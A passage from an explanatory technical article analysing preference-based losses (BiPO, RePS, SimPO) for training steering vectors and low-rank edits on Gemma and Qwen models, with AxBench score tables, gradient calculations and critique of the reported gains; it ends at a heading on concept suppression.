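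Kirk and colleagues also compared the vector with written personas of graded warmth. On a 10-point scale, one unit of steering moved Llama by 2.39 points, while an equivalent change in the prompt moved GPT-4o by 0.78 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.83. Because the models differ, these figures don't show how steering compares with prompting on any one model. The vector had a clearer advantage when simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through, as prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points and strongly steered ones by less than 0.25. Model size alone evidently doesn't prevent BiPO from working, at least with plenty of data and a target tone that the model can easily adopt.

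### Scores on AxBench

An out-of-place concept is a harder target. Wu and colleagues trained three kinds of edit on AxBench's concepts, using 72 pairs per concept, and compared BiPO with the language-modelling objective:

| Edit and objective | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Steering vector, language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
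| LoRA, BiPO | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.188 |
| LoRA, language modelling | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 |
| LoReFT, BiPO | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.084 |
| LoReFT, language modelling | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 |

An average of 0.217 means that at least 78 per cent of the answers scored zero. BiPO did so badly on these two models that Wu and colleagues left it out of their tests on larger ones.

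### Is the reference model to blame?

Wu and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call a hypothesis. It has three premises:

1. Answers that contain an out-of-place concept are very unlikely under the unsteered model.
2. A loss anchored to the unsteered model discourages large departures from its probabilities.
3. Producing such answers takes a large departure, so BiPO doesn't learn to produce them.

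The preferred answers are unlikely. In one training pair, the question is what a fixed asset is in finance, the concept is biochemical compounds, and the preferred answer likens the asset to a protein structure.

The claim about discouragement needs more care. Nothing in BiPO's loss pulls a steered answer back towards its old probability, because the loss keeps falling as Δ rises, however far Δ is from Δ₀. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out where perfect DPO training would end up. If a share a of raters prefers y⁺, then

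p(y⁺|x)/p(y⁻|x) = p₀(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁻|x) × (a/(1 − a))^(1/β)

The right-hand side is infinite when a is 1, as it effectively is when the operator has simply chosen the concept. In principle, then, the reference model doesn't limit how far training can go.

The reference term weakens the gradient during training. The gradient for each pair is proportional to σ(−β(Δ − Δ₀)). In the bridge example with the vector added, Δ is −10 and Δ₀ is −50, so this weight is σ(−4), or 0.018. Without the reference term it would be σ(1), or 0.73, which is about 40 times as large. The anchored loss therefore gives the pair little weight while the model still strongly favours the plain answer.

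Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction" and show that it matters when training whole models. Their remedy, HyPO, sets Δ₀ to zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. This improved results on two chatbot benchmarks by an average of 41.2 per cent relative to DPO. Chen and colleagues had already found that DPO rarely reverses the order of two replies when the reference model ranks them wrongly. The problem ought to be worse in concept steering, because there the reference model should favour the plain answer almost every time, whereas in ordinary preference data it ranks many pairs correctly.

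Even so, a weak training signal might only produce a short vector that points in the right direction, and AxBench lets the tester scale a vector up after training. The reference model could therefore explain the low scores only if it worsened the vector's direction or left the vector too short for the test's scaling factors to compensate.

The steering factors make the comparison unfair to BiPO. Wu and colleagues trained BiPO with the factor fixed at 1 and tested it at factors up to 10. For the other steering vectors on these models, they drew a factor between 2 and 20 at each training step and tested at factors up to 50. The drawn factors average 11, so the same change to the vector moved the activations 11 times as far, on average, as under BiPO. Wu and colleagues chose BiPO's factors to suit the method, but they report that training without sampled factors gave much more variable scores.

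The training schedule also differed from the original. On the 9B model, BiPO's vector got 72 updates at a learning rate of 0.08. Cao and colleagues used a rate of 0.0005 and, for the power-seeking vector, about 3,200 updates. The language-modelling vector did well with nearly the same settings as BiPO's, but it had the larger factors.

The size of the factors can't fully explain BiPO's low scores, though. For LoRA and LoReFT, the other objectives used factors drawn from between 0.2 and 2, which average 1.1, close to the single value listed for BiPO. BiPO still scored far lower with both edits. This makes it more likely that something in the loss itself lowers the scores, but the reference term is only one candidate. The language-modelling objective lacks that term, but it also has no rejected answer and doesn't train the edit in reverse. RePS, the loss from Wu and colleagues, drops the reference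 ratio but also changes several other things.

HyPO's rule would make a cleaner test. When BiPO adds the vector, the answer with the bridge is preferred and Δ₀ is negative, so the rule removes Δ₀. The rule keeps Δ₀ when BiPO subtracts the vector, because the plain answer is then preferred and Δ₀ is positive. Researchers could train four versions of the steering vector on the same pairs, with and without this rule, and with either a fixed factor or sampled factors. They would need to tune the learning rate separately for each version and test every vector over the same wide range of strengths.

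If the reference model is what keeps BiPO's scores low, removing it should raise them under both ways of choosing factors, most of all for the concepts to which the unsteered model assigns the lowest probability. If BiPO scores as well as the language-modelling objective when the only change is to sample factors, the low scores came from how Wu and colleagues trained it.

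## RePS: the loss without the reference ratio

Wu and colleagues designed Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS) as an alternative to BiPO. Like BiPO, RePS trains one edit in two directions, but it scores replies with a method from SimPO, a loss for training whole models without a reference model.

### SimPO

DPO scores a reply by how much training has changed its probability. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) points out that this doesn't match how the model generates answers, which depends only on its current probabilities. In about half of the training pairs, their DPO-trained model still assigned the rejected reply a higher mean log-probability per token than the preferred one.

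SimPO uses that mean as the score. If |y| is the number of tokens in a reply y, then

m(y) = log p(y|x) / |y|

and the loss for a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ is

−log σ( β m(y⁺) − β m(y⁻) − γ )

The constant γ is a target margin. Meng and colleagues got good results with β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) shows that the gradient for each pair is proportional to σ of minus the expression in the brackets. With β = 2 and γ = 1, this factor is 0.88 when the preferred reply trails by 0.5 per token, 0.5 when it leads by 0.5, and 0.05 when it leads by 2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, or correctly by only a small amount.

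The division by length matters because a log-probability falls as a reply gets longer. A 100-token reply and a 50-token reply that both average −1 per token have log-probabilities of −100 and −50. If the longer reply is preferred, a loss that compares these sums pushes its average towards −0.5 per token just to make the sums equal. Meng and colleagues found that this makes the model write long, repetitive text. DPO has less of this problem because a long reply also has a low log-probability under the reference model, and subtracting that cancels much of the effect of length.

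They tested each ingredient on Mistral-7B, starting once from the base model and once from the instruction-tuned one. The figures are the percentage of AlpacaEval comparisons that each version won against GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for answer length:

| Loss | From base model | From instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
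| SimPO without division by length | 11.9 | 19.1 |

The version in the last row has no reference model, yet it did worse than DPO. Removing the reference model helped only when the loss corrected for length in some other way, so we can't attribute a gain from RePS over BiPO to the missing reference ratio alone.

SimPO also has no term that keeps the model close to where it started. Meng and colleagues say their models stayed close anyway, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of large models. They warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. RePS trains on 72 pairs about a single concept, and its steering vectors use large learning rates of 0.04 or 0.08, so it lacks the first two safeguards. The damage is still limited because the edit can only add one vector to a frozen model and the operator can turn the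 steering factor down afterwards.

### The pairs and the two margins

A preference loss needs two replies to the same instruction, but AxBench's original data didn't have such pairs. Wu and colleagues kept the 72 GPT-4o-mini answers that contain the concept and generated a plain answer to each instruction. The sample command in the *AxBench* code uses Gemma-2-2B itself to generate the plain answers.

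In one pair, the instruction is to name some minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the concept is online gambling. The preferred answer is a paragraph in which one house pays out like a slot machine, while the plain answer is a bulleted list of ten houses. The answers differ in author and layout as well as concept, and all three differences affect how unlikely the preferred answer is under the unsteered model.

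At each training step, RePS computes two margins. For the first, it adds the vector to the activations and compares the replies, where yᶜ is the one with the concept and y is the plain one:

M⁺ = β⁺ m_add(yᶜ) − m_add(y)

For the second, it removes the vector's direction from the activations, and the plain reply becomes the preferred one:

M⁻ = β⁻ m_null(y) − m_null(yᶜ)

The loss is the sum of the two preference losses:

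−log σ(M⁺) − log σ(M⁻)

BiPO draws one direction for each batch, while RePS trains both every time. RePS also has no γ, and its weights multiply only the preferred reply, whereas SimPO's β multiplies both. They are

β⁺ = max( log p₀(y|x) − log p₀(yᶜ|x), 1 )

β⁻ = max( log p₀(yᶜ|x) − log p₀(y|x), 1 )

where p₀ is again the probability under the unsteered model. β⁺ measures how strongly that model favours the plain answer, with a floor of 1. The less likely the answer with the concept was to begin with, the more weight it gets. Since the unsteered model nearly always favours the plain answer, β⁻ is usually 1.

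### Removing a direction instead of reversing it

BiPO's second direction subtracts the vector. RePS replaces the subtraction with what Wu and colleagues call a nulling intervention:

h → h − (ReLU(h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

When the activation has a component in the direction of w, h · w is positive and the formula subtracts that component. Otherwise, ReLU outputs zero and the activation doesn't change. The length of w cancels out, so nulling depends only on the vector's direction and needs no steering factor. The idea comes from Dominic Widdows, who used it in 2003 to express "not" in document retrieval.

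The toy activations from the comparison of steering vectors and LoReFT show the difference. Their coordinates along the bridge direction were 2 for the Python question and 4 for the question about San Francisco:

| Question | Coordinate before | Steering vector, α = −5 | Nulling | LoReFT, α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list in Python | 2 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Sights in San Francisco | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

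Subtracting the vector pushes both activations past zero, into a region that may not represent anything in particular, while nulling sets both to zero.

A question about Python has little to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, so nulling mainly affects the part of the text where the reply mentions it. Once the words "Golden Gate" are in the text, later activations carry the concept, and removing it should make further mentions less likely. The negative term can therefore favour a vector the model uses to represent the bridge over one that merely triggers the word.

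LoReFT and LoRA have no single direction to null, so Wu and colleagues use negative steering factors instead, drawn from the same range as the positive ones. The last column of the table shows why this is a poor substitute. The LoReFT edit had learned to move the Python question a long way towards the bridge and the San Francisco question only slightly. Reversing the sign moves the Python question a long way in the other direction and leaves most of the bridge in the San Francisco one. Suppression should instead change the San Francisco question a lot and the Python question only slightly. Training on both terms may produce a compromise, but the terms conflict for an input-dependent edit in a way that they don't for a vector.

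### In what sense the loss is reference-free

As in the last section, Δ₀ is the unsteered model's log-probability of the steered reply minus that of the plain reply. β⁺ is −Δ₀ and β⁻ is Δ₀, each with a floor of 1. BiPO subtracts Δ₀ from the margin, while RePS multiplies by it. RePS is reference-free in that it doesn't divide any reply's probability by the reference model's, but it still needs the reference model to compute the weights.

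Because BiPO and RePS use Δ₀ differently, a very unlikely steered reply soon loses its weight in BiPO's gradient but keeps extra weight throughout training in RePS.

Using a reference model adds little compute or memory. Its probabilities don't change during training, so one can compute them once for each pair and store them. Meng and colleagues note that DPO could save memory in the same way. In steering, the reference model is the same model with the edit switched off, so there is no second copy to load. Any advantage RePS has over BiPO must therefore come from the gradient.

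### A worked example

Suppose that the plain answer to the Python question has 80 tokens and a log-probability of −40 under the unsteered model, and that the answer with the bridge has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −240. Partway through training, the means per token might look like this:

| Model | Plain answer | Bridge answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −0.5 | −2.4 |
| Vector added | −1.0 | −1.5 |
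| Direction nulled | −0.5 | −2.4 |

Nulling has no effect in this example, as if neither answer had anything along w to remove. The weights are β⁺ = −40 + 240 = 200 and β⁻ = max(−200, 1) = 1, which gives the margins

M⁺ = 200 × (−1.5) + 1.0 = −299

M⁻ = 1 × (−0.5) + 2.4 = 1.9

The positive term contributes 299 to the loss and the negative term 0.14.

A margin of −299 is far outside the range where σ makes any distinctions. When M is that negative, −log σ(M) is practically equal to −M, so the positive term becomes

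−200 m_add(yᶜ) + m_add(y)

Because the bridge answer has 100 tokens, 200 times its mean log-probability is twice its total log-probability. The first part is therefore the language-modelling loss on the bridge answer, multiplied by 2. The second part lowers the probability of the plain answer, with 1/200 of the weight.

The comparison between the two replies has almost disappeared, and further training doesn't restore it. Suppose the vector improves until the bridge answer averages −0.8 per token and the plain answer −3.0, a strong preference for the bridge. The table gives the value inside σ for the positive direction and the resulting gradient weight, before and after this improvement. It uses β = 0.1 for BiPO, and β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO.

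| Loss | Value before | Weight before | Value after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiPO | 13 | 0.000002 | 36 | practically 0 |
| SimPO | −2 | 0.88 | 3.4 | 0.03 |
| RePS as printed | −299 | 1 | −157 | 1 |
| RePS with β⁺ from means | −1.85 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 0.19 |

BiPO has practically stopped learning from this pair even at the earlier point, when the bridge answer's log-probability is −150 and the plain answer's is −80. SimPO learns from the pair until the preference is clear, then learns less from it, while RePS keeps training on it at full weight. For RePS to reach a margin of zero with the plain answer at −3.0, the bridge answer would have to average −0.015 per token, which would give the model a 22 per cent chance of writing that exact 100-token text.

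All this follows from Wu and colleagues' printed formula for β⁺, which uses the log-probabilities of whole replies even though the rest of the loss uses per-token means. If an implementation divided by length here too, β⁺ would be 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9, the last row of the table would apply, and RePS would behave much like SimPO.

As printed, the positive term differs from the language-modelling objective mainly in how it weights the examples. If the bridge answer had started at −90 instead of −240, β⁺ would be 50, and the pair would count for a quarter as much. The negative term hardly registers. Its gradient weight is σ(−1.9), or 0.13, against 200 on the bridge answer in the positive term, a ratio of about 1,500 to 1. With β⁺ computed from means, the ratio would be about 13 to 1. (The optimiser, AdamW, rescales the gradient as a whole, so these ratios matter more than the absolute sizes.)

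Some of Wu and colleagues' findings fit this reading. Their vectors trained with RePS and with the language-modelling objective pointed in similar directions and promoted similar tokens, but the language-modelling vectors were better at detecting concepts in text. The training schedules may account for part of this difference. On the 9B model, the hyperparameter search selected 216 updates for the RePS vector and 72 for the language-modelling vector.

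Wu and colleagues don't describe a run with both β⁺ and β⁻ fixed at 1, which would be a simple test of whether RePS needs the reference model. This would remove the unsteered model from the loss altogether, and the positive margin in the example would be −0.5, well within the range where σ changes noticeably with its input. If the scores stayed about the same, a reference-free comparison of the two replies would be enough. If they fell, the benefit of RePS would come largely from the extra weight on unlikely answers, which depends on the reference model.

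### Sampling the steering factor

Earlier researchers usually trained a vector at a factor of 1 and varied the factor only at inference. Wu and colleagues instead sample the factor during training. For steering vectors on the larger Gemma 3 models, they raise the sampling range from 2–20 to 20–200 and test at factors up to 400.

Their explanation is based on the length of the activations. An added vector has little effect if it is much shorter than the activation, and typical activation lengths differ between layers and models. Their trained vectors had lengths of about 20 to 30, so they chose factors that would bring the product αw up to roughly the length of the activations at that layer. With an average factor of 11, the product has a length of 220 to 330.

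The factor also affects how fast the edit changes during training. Adam-type optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient entry by entry, so each entry of w moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large the gradient is. At a learning rate of 0.08, a step changes each entry of the activation by about 0.08 if the factor is 1 and by about 0.8 if it is 10. A vector trained at a factor of 1 has to reach the same size of edit in much smaller steps, so its success depends more on the learning rate and the number of updates.

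This may be why Wu and colleagues' scores varied so much without sampled factors. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, also found that training at a factor of 1 doesn't produce effective vectors. But they got good results by learning a single factor along with the vector, provided the factor started out fairly large. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the factors' size rather than from sampling them at random. Randomness could still help, because a vector that has to lower the loss at a factor of 2 as well as at 20 should be less sensitive to the factor an operator picks later.

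Factor sampling can't explain any advantage of RePS over the language-modelling objective in these experiments, since Wu and colleagues used it for both.

### Variants that didn't make it

Wu and colleagues also describe a number of ideas that they tried and left out:

| Variant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Extra pairs for the negative direction, in which the prompt asks for the concept and the preferred answer leaves it out | Rejected on its scores |
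| Prompts that ask for the concept, either through an added instruction or by blending it into the question | Rejected on their scores |
| The positive term alone | Rejected on its scores |
| A strength that the edit learns to set for each token, on a continuous scale or from a short list | No significant gain, and slower |
| New training examples from a language model that had analysed the vector's failures | Minimal gain at a high cost |
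| A strength that changes over the course of the answer, for example by fading or stopping after a set number of tokens | Negligible gain |
| Steering only where a probe finds too little of the concept | Negligible gain |
| Random noise in the vector during training and use | Slight gain |

The third row seems to conflict with the calculation above. If the negative term contributes as little as the printed formula implies, dropping it should have made almost no difference. But Wu and colleagues give no scores for that variant, and they compared designs on a development set of only three concepts: online gambling, biochemical compounds, and names and places in legal cases. The best steering score varied by up to 0.05 when they repeated identical runs, so a small difference on three concepts could easily be noise.

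The failure of per-token strengths is more surprising. A steering vector is applied as strongly to the word "the" as to a word where the bridge would fit naturally, and Wu and colleagues suspected that this hurts fluency and attention to the instruction. If so, letting the strength vary should have helped. Perhaps 72 examples are too few to learn where to steer more strongly, or the layers above already smooth out much of the unevenness.

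Wu and colleagues found that the steered models scored higher when the training text left out the marker that ends an answer. They suspect that this is only because the language model doing the rating gives longer answers higher scores.

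## RePS on four Gemma models: how much of the gap closed

Wu and colleagues tested RePS on the two models that AxBench had used, Gemma-2-2B and 9B, and on two newer ones, Gemma-3-12B and 27B. Switching a steering vector from the language-modelling objective to RePS raised its score on all four. The switch closed 36 per cent of the gap with prompting at layer 20 of the 9B model, but only 4 per cent on the 12B model.

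### The experiment

Wu and colleagues trained three kinds of edit with each loss: a steering vector at one layer, and rank-4 LoRA and LoReFT edits at four layers each. LoReFT changed only the first five and last five tokens of the prompt, while the other two acted on every token. They trained each edit on 72 preference pairs per concept. For the Gemma 2 models, they used AxBench's 500 concepts per layer. For the Gemma 3 models, they used only 100 concepts to save computing time, all from the list for layer 20 of the 9B model.

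Every combination of edit and loss got the same tuning budget of 72 runs on a Gemma 2 model and 168 on a Gemma 3 model. For a vector, the runs covered 24 combinations of training settings at each of three layers on Gemma 2 and seven on Gemma 3. The final test on Gemma 3 used the layer selected in this search (22 on the 12B model and 24 on the 27B). On Gemma 2, the layers are set by AxBench's concept lists. Two of them, layer 20 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B, were not in the search, so the vectors there used settings that had worked best at other layers.

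Wu and colleagues chose the three development concepts for these runs by training RePS vectors for ten random concepts and keeping the three whose scores best tracked the average. Those three may be less representative for other losses and edits, which could give RePS a slight advantage in tuning.

Wu and colleagues also changed the training data for Gemma 3. AxBench sorts its concepts into text, code and maths, and it draws the training instructions for a maths concept from maths datasets, but it tests every concept on ordinary AlpacaEval instructions. They suspected that this mismatch hurts edits that have to learn from examples but doesn't affect prompting, so for Gemma 3 they took all the training instructions from the general text pool. They also let the Gemma 3 models write longer answers. Because of these changes, scores on the 12B model aren't directly comparable with scores on the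 9B, but methods can still be compared on the same model.

### The scores

| Method and objective | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector, language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
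| LoRA, language modelling | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, language modelling | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

RePS beat the language-modelling objective in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and both exceptions involved LoReFT. For LoRA, the gain was between 0.05 and 0.09 on the Gemma 2 models and less than 0.01 on the Gemma 3 models. Wu and colleagues think the margins shrank because the larger search on Gemma 3 improved every method. If so, RePS did better on Gemma 2 partly because it was less sensitive to imperfect settings.

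On the 2B model, five of the six edits beat the prompt on the first list of concepts, and three did on the second. LoReFT trained with the ordinary objective beat it on both lists, by 0.07 and 0.06, so a preference loss isn't needed to beat the weak prompt on this model.

On the larger models, the steering vector outscores the other two edits. To find the share of the gap that RePS closes, we divide its gain over the language-modelling objective by the gap between that objective and prompting. For the steering vector at layer 20 of the 9B model, the gain is 0.892 − 0.788 = 0.104 and the gap is 1.075 − 0.788 = 0.287, so RePS closes 36 per cent of it.

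| Steering vector | Gap with language modelling | Gap with RePS | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.035 | −0.058 | all of it |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.163 | 0.125 | 23% |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.287 | 0.183 | 36% |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.492 | 0.448 | 9% |
| 12B | 0.267 | 0.256 | 4% |
| 27B | 0.319 | 0.278 | 13% |

The 9 per cent at layer 31 should carry less weight because layer 31 is a poor place for a vector under either loss, and an operator free to choose would use layer 20. The Gemma 3 figures can't be discounted on these grounds, because the search chose the layer for those models. The gain of 0.011 on the 12B model is also small enough to be noise.

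The RePS vector's score is 83 per cent of the prompt's at layer 20 of the 2B and 9B models, 83 per cent on the 12B and 82 per cent on the 27B. Wu and colleagues write that RePS vectors "scale with model size", and the vectors' scores do rise from model to model, but the prompt's scores rise about as fast. These results don't suggest that the gap would close on a larger Gemma.

### "Substantially narrows the gap"

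In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Wu and colleagues write that RePS "substantially narrows the gap with prompting". On their conference poster, they call representation steering with RePS "competitive with prompting", which fits only the 2B model. Whether the abstract's claim is fair depends on the baseline one measures from.

ReFT-r1 was the best rank-1 method in the original benchmark. On the rank-1 leaderboard that accompanies the *AxBench* code, it averages 0.543 over the four Gemma 2 settings, compared with 0.720 for RePS and 0.894 for prompting. By that measure RePS closes half of the gap, so "substantially" is a reasonable word for it. But the steering vector that Wu and colleagues trained with the language-modelling objective already averages 0.650, so 0.107 of the 0.177 gain was achieved without the RePS loss. Sampled steering factors,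 more tuning and dropping ReFT-r1's additional task of detecting the concept probably account for much of that 0.107.

The leaderboard leaves out higher-rank edits, including LoReFT, the strongest competitor at layer 31 of the 9B model. In the original AxBench, LoReFT scored 0.764 on the layer 31 concept list. The best RePS edit on the same list, LoReFT trained with RePS, scored 0.759. So on one of the two 9B lists, the best edit was no closer to prompting's score than it had been in January 2025.

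Zhengxuan Wu, the paper's first author, was more cautious in Stanford NLP's *On representation steering*, a July 2025 blog post. Wu thought the edits had narrowed the gap but still lagged behind prompting, and that the methods that had appeared since AxBench were promising but not breakthroughs. Wu also rejected the usual argument that an edit at least needs much less computation. For a typical 7B model, Wu estimated, even a 400-token steering prompt adds well under 1 per cent to the computation once the whole context reaches a few thousand tokens. An edit that scores 17 per cent lower therefore needs some other advantage, and Wu suggested robustness against users who try to override a prompt that suppresses a concept.

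### A rerun, and a model from another family

Bao and colleagues repeated the RePS experiment at layer 20 of the 9B model. They randomly split each concept's test instructions ten times, using one part to choose the factor and the other for scoring. The scores averaged 0.877, close to the published 0.892, and ranged from 0.831 to 0.906 across splits. With the other two scores held fixed, RePS would close between 15 and 41 per cent of the gap, depending on the split.

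They also trained both kinds of vector on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, using 100 concepts. Prompting scored 1.060, the language-modelling vector 0.798 and the RePS vector 0.947. RePS closed 57 per cent of the gap, a larger share than on any Gemma model where a gap remained, so size alone doesn't explain the small gains on Gemma 3.

One explanation is that the baseline on Qwen was weaker. Bao and colleagues adapted Wu and colleagues' settings for Gemma-3-27B and acknowledge that their choices may not be the best. When they learned the steering factor during training instead of sampling it, the language-modelling vector improved from 0.798 to 0.919, nearly as much as it would have gained from switching to RePS. A preference loss with a learned factor reached 0.982, so its advantage over language modelling fell from 0.149 to 0.063. That is still 45 per cent of the gap with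 prompting, because the gap had also shrunk.

The same comparison, with learned factors throughout, favours the preference loss by 0.033 on Gemma-2-2B and by 0.065 on Gemma-2-9B. A modest advantage found by another group on three models is better evidence for the loss than any single figure from the original paper. For these runs, Bao and colleagues kept only the positive term of RePS. On the 9B model, that term alone scored 0.886, practically the same as the full loss, which supports the calculation that the negative term contributes very little to steering.

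The choice of loss has mattered less than the choice of steering factors during training. When the factors ranged from 60 to 600 instead of 20 to 200, the Qwen vectors' scores fell by 0.39 for each objective, to about 0.41 and 0.56. A plain steering vector from the original AxBench, trained with the factor fixed at 1, scored only 0.024 at layer 20 of the 9B model. Wu and colleagues' version, trained with the same objective but sampled factors, scored 0.788, and RePS added a much smaller 0.104 to that.

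### Why LoReFT fell behind

On the 2B model, LoReFT with the language-modelling objective beat the steering vector by 0.105 and 0.222, but on the 12B model it trailed by 0.505. This is odd because LoReFT is the more flexible edit. Wu and colleagues describe it as failing "almost catastrophically" on the larger models.

"Collapse" describes LoReFT's result on the 27B model better than its result on the 12B. Its score had hardly moved up to the 12B model, at 0.77 and 0.79 on the 2B, 0.72 and 0.73 on the 9B and 0.71 on the 12B. On the 12B model, the prompt and the vector both improved by a large amount and LoReFT didn't. On the 27B model, LoReFT's score fell to 0.129, which means that at least 87 per cent of its answers scored zero.

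The 27B LoReFT scores are hard to trust. In a note to the table of training settings, Wu and colleagues write that they left LoReFT out of the benchmark at this size because reasonable performance would have needed an impractical number of tuning runs. The table lists no settings for it, yet the main results include the two scores. The NeurIPS abstract and poster give no LoReFT scores, so they don't resolve the contradiction. The scores may come from early runs that Wu and colleagues never tuned properly. They are weak evidence of what LoReFT could do on a 27B model, and RePS's 0.436 against 0.129 doesn't show that its loss is better.

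The 12B result can't be due to LoReFT lacking capacity in the ordinary sense, because LoReFT can apply any steering vector to the tokens it edits. Either training failed to find a good edit, or editing only prompt tokens wasn't enough.

There are good reasons to suspect training. The edits had nominally equal budgets, but the grid that Wu and colleagues list for LoReFT on Gemma 3 contains only 24 different combinations, because its four layers are fixed. The vector's grid contains 168, and all the extra ones are used to find a good layer. This was a real advantage, because Wu and colleagues found that layers differ drastically in how well they can be steered. They concede that a more exhaustive search might raise the scores of both LoReFT and LoRA.

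The learning rate is a more specific possible cause. For LoRA and LoReFT on Gemma 3, Wu and colleagues report lowering the search range from 0.04–0.08 to 0.001–0.01 "to achieve good performance". But their final settings list a rate of 0.04 for LoReFT on the 12B model, four times the top of the lowered range. Unless this is a misprint, they obtained the 12B scores with a rate they had found too high.

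A rate of 0.04 is risky for this kind of edit, as a rough calculation shows. At the first training step on a single example, AdamW moves every entry in a row of W by about the learning rate, with signs that match the activation's. The changes therefore add up, and the new coordinate can move by as much as the learning rate times √d times the length of the activation. For a width of 3,584, that is 0.04 × 60 = 2.4 activation lengths in one step. At the lowered rates it would be between 0.06 and 0.6. The bound grows with the model's width, so larger models should need somewhat lower rates. This can't be the full explanation, though, because LoReFT worked tolerably on the 9B model with a rate of 0.04.

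The other possibility is where the edit is made. The Gemma 3 models wrote longer answers, and the effect of editing ten prompt tokens may fade before the answer ends, as *ReFT* suggested for arithmetic.

Two results suggest that placement isn't the main cause. LoRA acts on every token, yet it too beat the vector on the 2B model and trailed it by nearly 0.3 on both Gemma 3 models. LoRA and LoReFT share a rank of 4, an effect that depends on the input, four fixed layers and a small search grid. On Qwen2.5-32B, Bao and colleagues scored 1.049 with the language-modelling objective by adding a rank-1 vector to just four prompt tokens. Their answers were short, so the objection about length still partly holds, but the result shows that intervening on prompt tokens gives enough control over a large model.

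Bao and colleagues suspect overfitting. They think that inserting a concept is a rank-1 task and that a rank-4 edit uses its spare capacity to memorise accidental patterns in the 72 examples. In their trials on Gemma-2-2B, even a rank-1 ReFT-type edit could steer the model on the training instructions but not on new ones. Overfitting could well limit LoReFT on every model. It explains the reversal less convincingly, because their evidence comes from the 2B model, the one on which LoReFT did best in Wu and colleagues' experiments. An edit's parameter count also grows only in proportion to the model's width, so the risk of memorising shouldn't rise sharply between 9B and 12B.

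Poor tuning is probably the main cause, and the longer answers may add to it. Whatever the cause, the simplest edit is for now also the best one available on the larger models, and extra rank is unlikely to close the remaining gap with these recipes.

### What the two losses teach a vector

The two objectives produce vectors with high cosine similarity, so RePS's better score must come mostly from a fairly small change in direction. Any difference in their lengths should matter little, because AxBench tunes the steering factor after training.

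Wu and colleagues looked for the difference between the RePS and language-modelling vectors by steering much too hard. In their example, the user asks which herbs are suitable for drying, the concept is positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences, and the steering factor is 40. With either vector, the model fails to answer the question. The RePS vector produces gushing half-sentences about joyful moments and gatherings. The language-modelling vector produces mostly commas and short words such as "is", "that" and "on", with an occasional "joyful" or "delightful".

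They report that this pattern holds for all concepts, and infer that RePS vectors encode directions at the level of whole sequences, while the ordinary objective learns something closer to the meanings of single words. The inference is interesting, but the evidence is weak. The same factor can move activations by different amounts, because the vectors' learned lengths range from about 20 to 30. At a factor of 40, a vector could move an activation by anywhere from 800 to 1,200, so the vector with the more broken output may simply have moved activations further. The language model that rates fluency also gave the two kinds of vector similar scores as the factor rose, so the difference between them barely affects the benchmark results.

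The language-modelling vectors' advantage in detecting concepts fits Wu and colleagues' account a little better. They expected it, reasoning that recognising a concept in a text depends on the low-level word meanings that the ordinary objective picks up. But in AxBench, good detection did not reliably go with good steering, so weaker detection doesn't suggest that RePS vectors have captured something deeper. It shows only that the small change in direction also has a measurable effect outside steering.

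### Attempts to close the rest

Varying the steering strength from token to token barely improved RePS. Wu and colleagues tried cosine and linear schedules, borrowed from those used to lower learning rates during training, and also drew the steering direction at random at each step, much as a model samples its next word. If constant steering strength were the main reason for the remaining gap, at least one of these variants should have made a visible difference.

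Another possible cause is the training data. Bao and colleagues point out that AxBench's examples train a model to include the concept but not to balance it against answering the question. The example answers support this. The one about Christmas colours, where the concept is biochemical compounds, has more words about antioxidants and calcium signalling than about Christmas. Even a vector that reproduced such answers perfectly would make the model neglect the user's question.

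Wu and colleagues generated extra examples from a vector's failures. These hardly helped, but they still came from outside the model. Wu and colleagues say they have not explored taking training examples from the steered model, whose own answers would be more natural for it to produce. With an instruction in its prompt, a Gemma 3 model already writes answers that score about 1.5 on average.

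## Suppressing a concept, with and without a user who pushes back

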